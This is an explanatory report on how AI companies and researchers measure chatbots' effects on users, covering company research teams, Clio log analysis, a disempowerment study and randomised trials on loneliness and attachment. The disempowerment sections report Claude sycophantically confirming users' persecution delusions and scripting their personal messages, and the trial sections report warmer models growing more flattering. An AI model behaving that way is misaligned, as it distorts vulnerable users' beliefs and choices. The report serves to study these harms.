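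Before the council formally existed, OpenAI consulted several of the experts about parental controls for ChatGPT. They advised on which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and their comments influenced the tone of those messages. Their advice had a documented effect on the product, though OpenAI had already decided to build the controls.

### Meta's Responsible AI team

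Bakalar had previously worked at Meta, where she also saw the company break up a central team. *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了* ("Silicon Valley's giants no longer need ethicists"; 波波夫, 2026) describes her career there. Facebook, as Meta was then called, recruited well-known academics after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on about 87 million users. Bakalar, a political scientist, joined its Responsible AI team in May 2019. She turned abstract principles into checks engineers could carry out, and led work on a framework for ethical review at every stage of a product's life.

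In 2023 Meta broke up its separate Responsible AI team to develop large models faster. According to 波波夫, ethical review then became a formality, and Bakalar moved to OpenAI because of this. That reason for her move is doubtful, since Ramesh reports that she remained Meta's chief ethicist until August 2025, well over a year after the break-up. 波波夫's essay also comes from the research institute of Tencent, a Chinese technology company that competes with American AI developers. The essay is more persuasive when it argues that ethicists in companies like Meta often have prestige without authority. A reviewer who can only advise has little leverage when a team is in a hurry to launch.

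### What the jobs involve

An Anthropic advert for a societal impacts research scientist describes a largely technical job. The researcher looks for patterns in how people use Claude, then builds tests of how the model behaves, for example whether it gives good advice when the stakes are high. To get the model changed, the researcher works with the fine-tuning team, which adjusts how a trained model behaves, and with the teams for safeguards, policy and interpretability (the study of how a model works internally). The researcher also publishes papers and explains the results to policymakers.

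Anthropic wanted people with a background in machine learning, data science or another technical field, and described previous research on societal impacts as "a plus but not required". The AI Security Institute's Human Influence team also recruits psychologists. This is partly because Anthropic's researcher would mostly analyse logs and test models, while the British team runs experiments on people. But someone trained only in machine learning may not know how psychologists measure loneliness or dependence, or how easily those measures can give misleading results. Ganguli addresses this through what he calls "team science", in which people with different training work on one problem. Kunal Handa, for example, was studying how babies learn concepts before he joined.

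Anthropic also wanted candidates who would follow the team's priorities rather than bring a fixed research agenda. University researchers normally have more freedom. But Anthropic also advertised for people who could write up results well even when they were null, meaning the study found no effect. Journals and companies both tend to neglect such results.

OpenAI consults psychiatrists, psychologists, paediatricians and experts in crisis intervention through its Global Physician Network. They help the company decide how ChatGPT should behave and test its replies to realistic situations. A psychiatrist can recognise that a kind and fluent reply would encourage a delusion, which an engineer might miss. Their reviews improve the testing of the model, but they cannot establish how it affects people over time, such as how a user feels a month later.

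Economists at Anthropic study both the wider economy and the company's own choices. Anton Korinek, on leave from the University of Virginia, leads research on how AI could transform economic activity. Zoë Hitzig, who previously researched AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, works on connecting economics to the training of models. Peter McCrory, the chief economist, wants to find out whether Anthropic can steer its technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them, but said in The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) that he did not know whether this was possible. His colleagues also produce work for governments, such as a review of the evidence on worker retraining programmes.

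Societal impacts researchers work under Ganguli, whose team is now part of Clark's institute, along with the economic research group. Because Clark is a co-founder, the researchers are closer to the top of the company than a small team usually is.

Pay is another attraction. Field reported that salaries in the industry often reach hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, plus stock options that may be worth millions. The AI Security Institute pays less. Stock options also give company researchers a financial interest in the success of the product they study, which civil servants and most academics do not have.

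*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as its use of AI agents grew. By August 2026, agents working interactively with staff were running six hours for every hour that employees worked. Hiring managers increasingly looked for autonomy and judgement over technical expertise. Anthropic advertised the societal impacts job at both junior and senior levels, but if the trend continues, people without experience may find it harder to enter the field.

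### Access to data and power over products

Research groups such as Anthropic's Societal Impacts team are best placed to see how large numbers of people use a product. They can follow a pattern across many conversations and choose what to investigate next, but they can't see what happens after a conversation ends. McCain told Field that the team often had to guess what people did with Claude's answers, so Ganguli wanted to add surveys and interviews. The team also has to persuade other teams to act. Most members wanted Anthropic to use their research more in its models and in products such as the consumer chatbot.

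Product safety teams have more direct power because they run the systems that detect and block misuse. But most concentrate on obvious harms such as scams and weapons, so they may never notice users' gradual loss of confidence or friendships. The two kinds of team can make up for each other's weaknesses. For example, before the 2024 American elections, Anthropic's Societal Impacts team built and ran tests of how people might misuse Claude, and the safety team used the results to decide what to work on first.

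An advisory council has less access and less power than either. OpenAI's council members have jobs elsewhere, learn about the company's plans at meetings and briefings, and cannot stop a launch. Their main advantage is independence, because a professor at Northwestern or Harvard can object to a product without risking their salary, and the objection may have influence if it becomes public. But OpenAI chose the members and decides what to consult them about.

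Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude's users and analysed the results, while Anthropic collected the data. The groups had no say over the product.

### Whether the teams are public relations

A sceptic could argue that companies employ these researchers mainly to look responsible. Field wrote that the Societal Impacts team had done perhaps more than any other to build Anthropic's reputation as the "safe" AI company. The team's work needs the company's approval, and public relations staff stayed with Field throughout the visit to Anthropic's offices. Ganguli gives public trust as one reason for publishing uncomfortable findings. Fewer than one in 200 employees belonged to the team, a small commitment for a company that describes the effects of AI as a central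 concern.

Yet the team's findings have changed how Anthropic operates. When its researchers and the safeguards team used Clio to check the company's monitoring, they found people using Claude to write explicit sexual stories, and a network of bots, missed by Anthropic's automated filters, using free accounts to produce spam meant to rank highly in search results. The company improved its detection of coordinated misuse, made Clio part of its safety monitoring and let the team publish an account of the failure. Public relations alone would not have required any of this. But most of what is publicly known about the case comes from the people who did the work, and catching spammers also saves Anthropic money.

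The study of Anthropic's workforce is a similar case. Wilmers and colleagues found that the company is hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, an awkward result for an AI company to report. But they also found that employees produced more code and closed more sales as they adopted AI tools, which is good advertising for the tools Anthropic sells.

Companies may find it harder to follow their experts' advice when doing so would cost them money. OpenAI faced this choice over "adult mode", a plan to let ChatGPT write erotica. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced the plan in October 2025, hours after the company introduced its wellbeing council, and suggested that adult mode would increase growth and revenue. The council's members unanimously objected when OpenAI briefed them in January 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's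 own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that children would get around the age checks. One member mentioned users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI told the council that it intended to go ahead anyway.

OpenAI postponed the launch in early March and shelved the plan indefinitely later that month. The council may have contributed to this decision, but its unanimous objection in January had not stopped the plan, and there were several other reasons to drop it. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reported that employees and investors had also objected. The age-detection system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults, and ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18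 each week. OpenAI was also cutting back elsewhere. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reported that the company had shut down its video app, Sora, in the same week.

These cases suggest that findings change products most easily when the change also suits the business. But the public record is biased towards changes that companies are proud of and disputes that someone leaks to journalists. A study that led to an unannounced improvement, or one that managers quietly dropped, may leave no public trace.

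Resignations are weak evidence unless the person explains what happened. When the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but he did not say which decisions he meant. Anthropic thanked him for his work and told CNN (2026) that he had not been its head of safety.

Commercial pressure on the researchers may increase. In November 2026 Anthropic began presenting its shares to investors ahead of a planned stock market listing, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*. If the company lists, researchers who find a harm may have to report it to an employer whose share price could fall as a result. Ganguli told Field in 2025 that he had never felt unsupported by Anthropic's leaders in four years, but that was before the investor presentations began.

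Company researchers also lack the protection that tenure gives many professors. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, by their own account partly over their contacts with outside organisations. All three worked on keeping AI systems under control, not on how chatbots affect users. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied acting outside their jobs and wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its employees may work with outsiders.

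## Reading conversation logs at scale

AI companies hold too many conversations for people to read, and few users would want a stranger reading about their divorce or diagnosis. The companies therefore use privacy-preserving log analysis, in which a model labels conversations and researchers see only aggregated categories. Anthropic and OpenAI have used automated labelling to estimate how often conversations show signs of psychosocial harm.

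### How Clio works

Anthropic's tool for this is Clio (now Anthropic Insights). Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe each step.

An analyst starts by drawing a sample. To find out what people use Claude for, Tamkin and colleagues took a million random conversations from about a week in October 2024, leaving out business customers. Sampling Claude's replies instead of whole conversations gives more weight to long conversations, because they contain more replies. The analyst can also narrow the sample with a yes-or-no question, as Anthropic did when it looked for conversations about American politics before the 2024 election.

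A small, cheap model then reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wants done. Its instructions are to answer in at most two sentences and leave out names, places and anything else that could identify someone. For some questions, the answer is a number instead, such as a rating from 1 to 5 of how worrying the conversation is.

Next, Clio groups the answers by meaning. Software converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a standard algorithm called k-means groups the lists. There may be thousands of groups, but Anthropic keeps the exact count secret because someone running a network of fake accounts could use it to work out how much activity would go unnoticed.

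Clio discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few separate accounts. If it checked only the number of conversations, one person's two hundred conversations about a rare illness might form a group. Tamkin and colleagues do not give either minimum.

A larger model names and describes each remaining group. It reads 50 answers from the group and 50 similar ones from outside it, so that the name distinguishes the group from its neighbours. Finally, a model rates each name and description for privacy, and Clio removes any that could identify a person or a small organisation.

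Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the process with a public collection of chatbot conversations. One user asked how to make a father character for the video game Minecraft. Clio summarised this as a request for help with a character in a modified version of the game, then placed it in a group about video game development. The researcher sees the group's name, description and size, but never the user's question. The researcher can also break the group down by language or conversation length, and view the groups on a map or in a tree that nests them inside a few dozen broad categories.

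The team tested the privacy protections on 5,000 conversations. Private information appeared in about 10% of the original conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. These judgements came from an automated checker that had been right on 98% of a separate set of test examples. The results are good evidence that the layers work in ordinary use, but not a mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper by outside researchers on extracting private information from the tool's output, has since challenged the protections. In its pilot with outside research groups, Anthropic had staff read every group description before sharing it.

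The protections are also weaker when Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules. Anthropic then drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. It had to trace accounts this way to ban the spam network described earlier.

Clio's labels are fairly accurate. When people checked 200 summaries against the conversations, they judged 96% of them accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the topics. In another test, Clio put 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations in the right broad category, and 84% in a similar set about harmful subjects. Claude had written these conversations to fit the categories, which probably made them easier to sort than real ones. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio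 cost about $49.

### The disempowerment study

A survey of topics can show that people ask Claude about their relationships, but not whether the answers are good for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to look for disempowerment. Anthropic uses this term for cases where an AI shapes a user's beliefs, values or actions in ways that compromise the user's own judgement.

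The researchers distinguish three ways this can happen. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the example of a user who is having trouble with a partner and asks whether the partner is manipulative. If Claude agrees without question, the user may end up with a false belief ("reality distortion"). If it tells the user to put self-protection ahead of communication, it may displace the user's own priorities ("value judgement distortion"). If it drafts an angry message and the user sends it unchanged, the user may have acted against their own values ("action distortion").

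A transcript seldom reveals whether a user's partner really is manipulative or what the user values most. Sharma and colleagues therefore measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation is of a kind that could lead to disempowerment. They compare it to the power a doctor has over a patient, which may do no harm. Their definition excludes most loss of skill, such as forgetting how to navigate by the stars because one has GPS, so the study provides little evidence on whether people are becoming less competent.

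The sample was 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as plain coding help, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233, about 7% of the sample, from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. The rates below are shares of the whole sample, and those for mild and moderate cases are approximate.

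| Potential for | Example of mild | Example of severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude lets a small factual error pass | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on values | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
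| Action distortion | The user asks for input on small decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but chatbots have many users. Sharma and colleagues calculated that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

The risk was much higher in personal conversations. About 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Opus 4.5 also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, severe attachment to Claude in 1 in 1,200, and severe dependence on Claude for everyday life in 1 in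 2,500.

According to Clio's group descriptions, users in the worst cases of reality distortion said they were being watched or persecuted, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". Claude usually agreed with a false belief the user already held, which is sycophancy, and seldom invented one itself. The user then built on Claude's answer. In one pattern of action distortion, Claude wrote romantic messages word for word, chose the emojis and told the user how many hours to wait before sending them.

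In some conversations, users' own messages suggested that the potential harm had occurred. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations (0.048%), a user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In about 1 in 5,600 others (0.018%), a user appeared to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a message drafted by Claude, which they later regretted. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice often don't return to say so. That is reasonable, but they had only a handful of known examples to test this part of the method on, so wrongly flagged conversations could also have inflated the figures.

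### Ratings and change over time

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down, which shares its text with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted a false belief, presumably because they still believed it. The share was below average when users had apparently acted against their values, as would be expected, since the researchers identified many of those cases by the user's expressions of regret.

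Companies train chatbots partly on what people prefer, and many use a preference model, which predicts how highly people would rate a reply. To see whether such a model would encourage disempowerment, the researchers prepared 360 artificial conversations that invited Claude to take over the user's judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and a preference model picked the ones it scored highest. This barely changed the share of disempowering replies. Training on those scores would probably not make the problem much worse, but it would not solve it either.

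The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal topics cannot fully explain the increase. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built up over several months, and a new model alone should have produced a sudden jump. Anthropic also reports that its models have become less sycophantic with each generation, which is evidence against the models having caused the rise.

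The trend may reflect a change in who gives ratings. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people click thumbs down over broken code, so personal conversations make up a larger share of those rated. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations, so the trend is weak evidence that Claude was becoming more harmful.

### OpenAI's classifiers and crisis estimates

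OpenAI's main study of emotional use relied on a fixed set of questions instead of deriving groups from the data. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab wrote 25 classifiers, programs that each use a model to check a conversation for a particular sign of emotional use.

Five broad classifiers check a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or dependence on ChatGPT. Another twenty check for more specific signs, such as whether the user seeks support or whether ChatGPT calls the user "honey". A specific classifier runs only if a related broad one has detected a sign. This saves a lot of computing, but if the broad classifiers miss a lonely user, the related specific ones don't run and can't correct the mistake.

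The team focused on ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode because they expected spoken conversation to encourage emotional use. They compared randomly chosen users of this mode with heavy users, defined as anyone who was among its top 1,000 users by number of messages on at least one day. They also matched the labels with survey answers.

OpenAI's announcement of this study, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), gives its size as "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions". Phang and colleagues report roughly 36 million automated classifications of just over 3 million conversations. The 40 million and 36 million figures probably describe the same work, since each conversation received about twelve labels on average. The number of conversations is a better measure of how much evidence the study had.

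Most of the conversations contained no signs of emotional engagement. Even among heavy users, only a small group often had conversations with such signs, and people in that group were more likely to regard ChatGPT as a friend.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how common more serious problems were. In a given week, 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Based on 800 million weekly users, the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* put the first two groups at about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The categories overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice.

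These percentages are not comparable with Anthropic's, because OpenAI counted people and Anthropic counted conversations. Someone who talks to ChatGPT thirty times in a week has thirty chances to appear in OpenAI's figure. The unit makes a big difference even within OpenAI's data, where possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages, a seventh of the share of users who showed them.

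OpenAI also used real conversations to check whether an update to its default model had worked. It estimated that replies falling short of its standards had become 65% less common in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, and about 80% less common in those about emotional reliance. Clinicians reviewed the standards, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time when rating individual replies. The estimates suggest that replies improved by those standards, but they don't measure outcomes for users.

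### Why rare cases are hard to count

Even a very accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the conversations it flags if it is looking for something rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,300 conversations really does involve severe reality distortion. A classifier catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags just 0.1% of all other conversations. In a million conversations, it would produce these results:

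| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 692 | 77 | 769 |
| Other conversations | 999 | 998,232 | 999,231 |
| All conversations | 1,691 | 998,309 | 1,000,000 |

Only 692 of the 1,691 flags, or 41%, are correct. A researcher who counted flags would report a rate of about 1 in 590, more than twice the true one. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.01% of other conversations instead of 0.1%, 87% of its flags would be correct.

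These error rates are assumptions. Anthropic's classifier must wrongly flag a smaller share than in the example, because it flagged about 769 conversations per million for severe reality distortion, fewer than the false flags alone in the table. The first round of screening helps, because 93% of conversations never reach the main classifier. But in a test on rated conversations, screening also removed about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

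The number of Anthropic's 769 flags that are correct is unknown. To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, three for distortion and four for amplifying factors. Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Sharma and colleagues do not report a false-flag rate, and 50 conversations are far too few to measure such a small rate. Errors of one level could also greatly inflate the number of severe ratings, because Opus 4.5 rated about five conversations as moderate for reality distortion for every one it rated as severe. If it had wrongly rated a tenth of the truly moderate conversations as severe, they would make up more than half of the severe ones. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

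OpenAI makes the same point about its own estimates, comparing them to a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It accepts some false flags to avoid missing too many people in danger. That is sensible when the aim is to offer someone a crisis line, since an unnecessary offer does little harm. False flags are a bigger problem when the aim is to count people, and OpenAI does not say in its post whether it corrected its percentages for them. It does say that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

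### What the logs leave out

The wording of a question partly determines what researchers find. Clio groups conversations by a model's answers to a question about each one, so asking about the topic would sort the same conversations differently from asking about the user's writing style. Rating scales have a similar problem. In the disempowerment study, confirming a delusion and supplying made-up information can both count as severe reality distortion, though they may affect a user very differently. Sharma and colleagues wrote one of their scales to find people who treated Claude as a master or guru. It also picked up conversations in which users made Claude call them "Master", which were the second most common type among the 539 conversations in that analysis. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published the prompts they used, so outsiders can try other wordings, but not on the original conversations.

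Using Claude to judge Claude's conversations adds another uncertainty, because if one version fails to recognise a delusion while talking to a user, a related version may also miss it when reading the transcript. Comparing Claude's ratings with a person's can reveal these misses, but only if the comparison covers many more than 50 conversations.

Researchers also cannot see the user's life outside the chat. Suppose a woman describes how her partner treats her, and Claude calls it abusive and tells her to leave. This could count as value judgement distortion even if her description is accurate and Claude's clear answer helped her. The researchers recognise that deferring to someone else's judgement is often harmless, but they can seldom tell from a transcript when it is.

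Dependence that grows over months is hard to detect from single conversations. Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether someone who asked for advice in December had been asking every night since June. Phang and colleagues came closer by following about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode for three months, but they still saw only what those users said to ChatGPT. Clio's results may omit the rarest harms, because a single user in an extreme crisis will not form a group large enough to pass its privacy rules. Tamkin and colleagues therefore warn that Clio is not useful for finding isolated cases.

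The logs also lack a comparison group. A man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him might have found people to agree with him on an internet forum if he had never used Claude. The link between the amplifying factors and disempowerment does not establish whether using Claude made a difference, because Opus 4.5 rated both from the same transcript and a user's dramatic language could have raised both ratings.

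OpenAI's results on voice show that logs can be misleading without random assignment. In a preliminary analysis of about 400,000 conversations, most of the classifiers for emotional signs flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text conversations. But in a randomised trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab, text users showed more emotional signs per message. The two analyses counted the signs differently, so they do not directly contradict each other, but one likely reason for the gap is that people who choose to speak to ChatGPT already differ from those who type.

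Each study also covers only one company's users. Software development accounted for about 40% of the Claude conversations in the disempowerment study, which lowers the overall rates. The rates could be much higher for a chatbot that people use mainly for companionship. Sonnet 4.5 handled 62% of Claude conversations that week, so the rates may not apply to later models. Phang and colleagues analysed only conversations in English. Neither company's logs cover apps that other firms sell as friends or romantic partners, where emotional dependence may be most common.

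## Randomised trials of wellbeing and attachment

Conversation logs can show that a lonely person talks to a chatbot every night, but not whether that person would be less lonely without it. Randomised controlled trials can answer such questions. Gausen calls them the "gold standard" for measuring how AI influences people.

One important trial varied ChatGPT's features, another varied a chatbot's personality, and a third paid people to stop using AI assistants. Their results on loneliness look inconsistent, largely because each trial made a different comparison.

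### Voice, text and topic: the MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran alongside the log analysis by Phang and colleagues. Nearly 1,000 Americans completed the trial, talking to ChatGPT (then running GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

The team randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also assigned each person one of three kinds of topic, which made nine conditions in total. Some people could talk about anything, some received a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, and others received an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

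Questionnaires measured four outcomes:

- loneliness, meaning how isolated people felt, on a scale from 1 to 4
- socialising with family and friends, from 0 to 5
- emotional dependence, judged by questions about craving the chatbot, from 1 to 5
- problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages other parts of life, from 1 to 5.

Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely on average and socialised slightly less. Neither change is good evidence of ChatGPT's effects, because everyone in the trial used it. Holidays or the time of year could have caused both.

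Random assignment does allow comparisons between the conditions. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those given either the neutral or the engaging voice ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than text users. They were also less dependent, by 0.07 points with the neutral voice and 0.11 with the engaging one. People given personal prompts ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but 0.06 points less dependent. Differences this small are unlikely to be noticeable in daily life.

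Adjusting for time also weakens these comparisons. Users of the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day on average and text users for 4.4, so the assigned mode affected how long people talked. Comparing people who each spent six minutes a day therefore means comparing keener-than-average text users with typical engaging-voice users, which loses some of the protection that random assignment gives.

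The most widely reported result was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent, with more problematic use and less contact with other people. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the first five minutes, so these are correlations.

Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues argue in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* that distressed people may simply have used the chatbot more. They imagine a participant called Jonny, whose loneliness score falls from 32, the maximum, to 22. He is still lonelier than most people, so heavy use by people like him could make the chatbot look harmful even though he has improved. Fang and colleagues took starting scores into account, in effect comparing Jonny with people who started out about as lonely, so the example is less damaging than it seems. However, this adjustment can't account for events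 during the trial, such as a divorce that leaves someone lonelier and keener to talk to ChatGPT. Assigning the amount of use at random, as Ophir and colleagues recommend, would deal with this problem.

Ophir and colleagues also suggest that the main lesson should be the average fall in loneliness, but there was no group that did not use ChatGPT, so nobody can tell whether ChatGPT caused the fall. Their point about the size of the effects is stronger. Participants used ChatGPT for just over five minutes a day on average, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. Ophir and colleagues accept that such light use also means nobody can conclude that chatbots are safe.

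### Warm and cold chatbots: the AI Security Institute trial

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) at the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford varied the chatbot's personality instead. They wanted to know whether a chatbot that tries to befriend people leaves them wanting more of its company even as they enjoy it less. Psychologists distinguish "wanting" from "liking" because people with addictions can crave things they no longer enjoy.

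A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The team trained a "steering vector", a pattern of numbers that can be added to these lists. Adding it makes the model write as if it wanted a relationship with the user, joking, showing interest in the user and claiming to have feelings and experiences. Subtracting it makes the model cold and formal. A multiplier from −1 to +1 sets the strength. The researchers used Meta's Llama 3.1 because they needed access to the model's internal workings.

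They steered the models rather than describing each personality in written instructions, which users can override. In tests where simulated users asked for a different style, such as "act more like a tool", models given written instructions changed much more than strongly steered ones. However, steering also made the model more sycophantic as it made it warmer, so the trial cannot separate the effects of friendliness from those of flattery.

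The main trial began with 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and race. Those who continued talked to one of five versions of a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomly assigned them to discuss emotional topics or debate UK policy, and to use a model with or without memory of earlier conversations, though memory made little difference.

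In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because participants had come to find the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more engaging than at first.

Attachment grew over the same period. Each week participants rated how sad they were that their conversations had ended. Users of warm versions gave ratings 6 points higher on average, and the gap widened over the month. They also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship. Both effects peaked at a moderate setting of +0.5. The team also scored 100 AI models on the same behaviour, and the typical model released in 2025 corresponded to a setting of about +0.3.

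Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose both the chatbot and a paid daily task. Losing the task may have saddened people in every group, but it cannot explain why users of warm versions were sadder than users of cold ones.

#### The farewell test

At the end of the trial, participants could leave or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Because saying goodbye took extra time, it is better evidence of attachment than a questionnaire answer. Of those who had talked to the chatbot for a month, 44% chose to say goodbye, compared with about 28% in a separate trial in which 1,506 people had only one session. The share was therefore a little over one and a half times as high among the month-long users. Kirk and colleagues describe these users as twice as likely to say goodbye, but their estimate of 2.02 is a ratio of odds. Dividing the month-long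 users' odds of 0.79 (44 to 56) by 2.02 gives 0.39, which corresponds to a share of 28%.

The researchers recruited both groups from the same pool but did not randomly assign people to use a chatbot for a month or for a single session. Some people may also have said goodbye out of politeness. Within the month-long trial, where the researchers did randomly assign people to chatbot versions, warm versions did not receive significantly more goodbyes than cold ones overall, partly because so many people said goodbye to the coldest version. Of those people, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for any other version. The farewell test is therefore better evidence that attachment grows with familiarity than that warmth causes it.

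#### Dependence and wellbeing

The team also looked for participants whose sadness at parting grew while their enjoyment fell, which they treated as a sign of developing dependence. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. The researchers would expect one more person to show it for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 people given a warm version and emotional topics instead of a cold version and policy debates. These figures are based on trends in people's ratings over four weeks and are not diagnoses.

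The warm versions did not improve participants' wellbeing. After a month, the difference in emotional health between users of warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). The 95% confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data, ran from −0.05 to 0.05, so any average difference was probably very small.

People who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health afterwards than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had stayed about the same. This comparison was between two trials and was not randomised either. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations did no direct damage but took time that people could have spent on something more useful.

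### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of taking AI away from people who already used it. Trials that give people a chatbot show only how it affects new users, who are becoming harder to find. The researchers randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from other devices.

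The control group gave up AI for a day so that both groups would feel they were in a study of abstinence. Otherwise, the treatment group might have reported feeling better just because they had given something up and expected it to help.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the control group (p = 0.03, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time). This effect is small. If the groups had started out the same, a random person from the two-week group would be less lonely than one from the control group about 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect.

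People in the two-week group also saw others in person more often and felt better supported. They spent more time socializing than the control group, and this gap grew significantly over the two weeks, although the average difference over the whole period was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). They did not work noticeably more or less. Abstinence had no significant effect on their emotional state or broader wellbeing.

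The fall in loneliness is surprising because most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues think AI removes small reasons to talk to people, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. When asked how their social lives had changed, about 8% of the two-week group mentioned asking people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, while 42% reported little or no change. A statistical analysis suggested that socialising more explained part of the fall. But the researchers had not planned that analysis or assigned anyone to socialise, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

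Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered the final survey. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from giving it up. The amount of time people normally spent on AI each day did not affect how much they benefited, which is hard to reconcile with a simple theory that loneliness rises with AI use.

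### Why the results differ

Fang and colleagues compared some ChatGPT users with others, and Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with cold ones. If every version kept people from seeing their friends to the same extent, neither comparison would show it. Zhao and colleagues compared using AI with hardly using it, so their finding that AI affects loneliness does not contradict the finding that warm and cold chatbots affect it equally.

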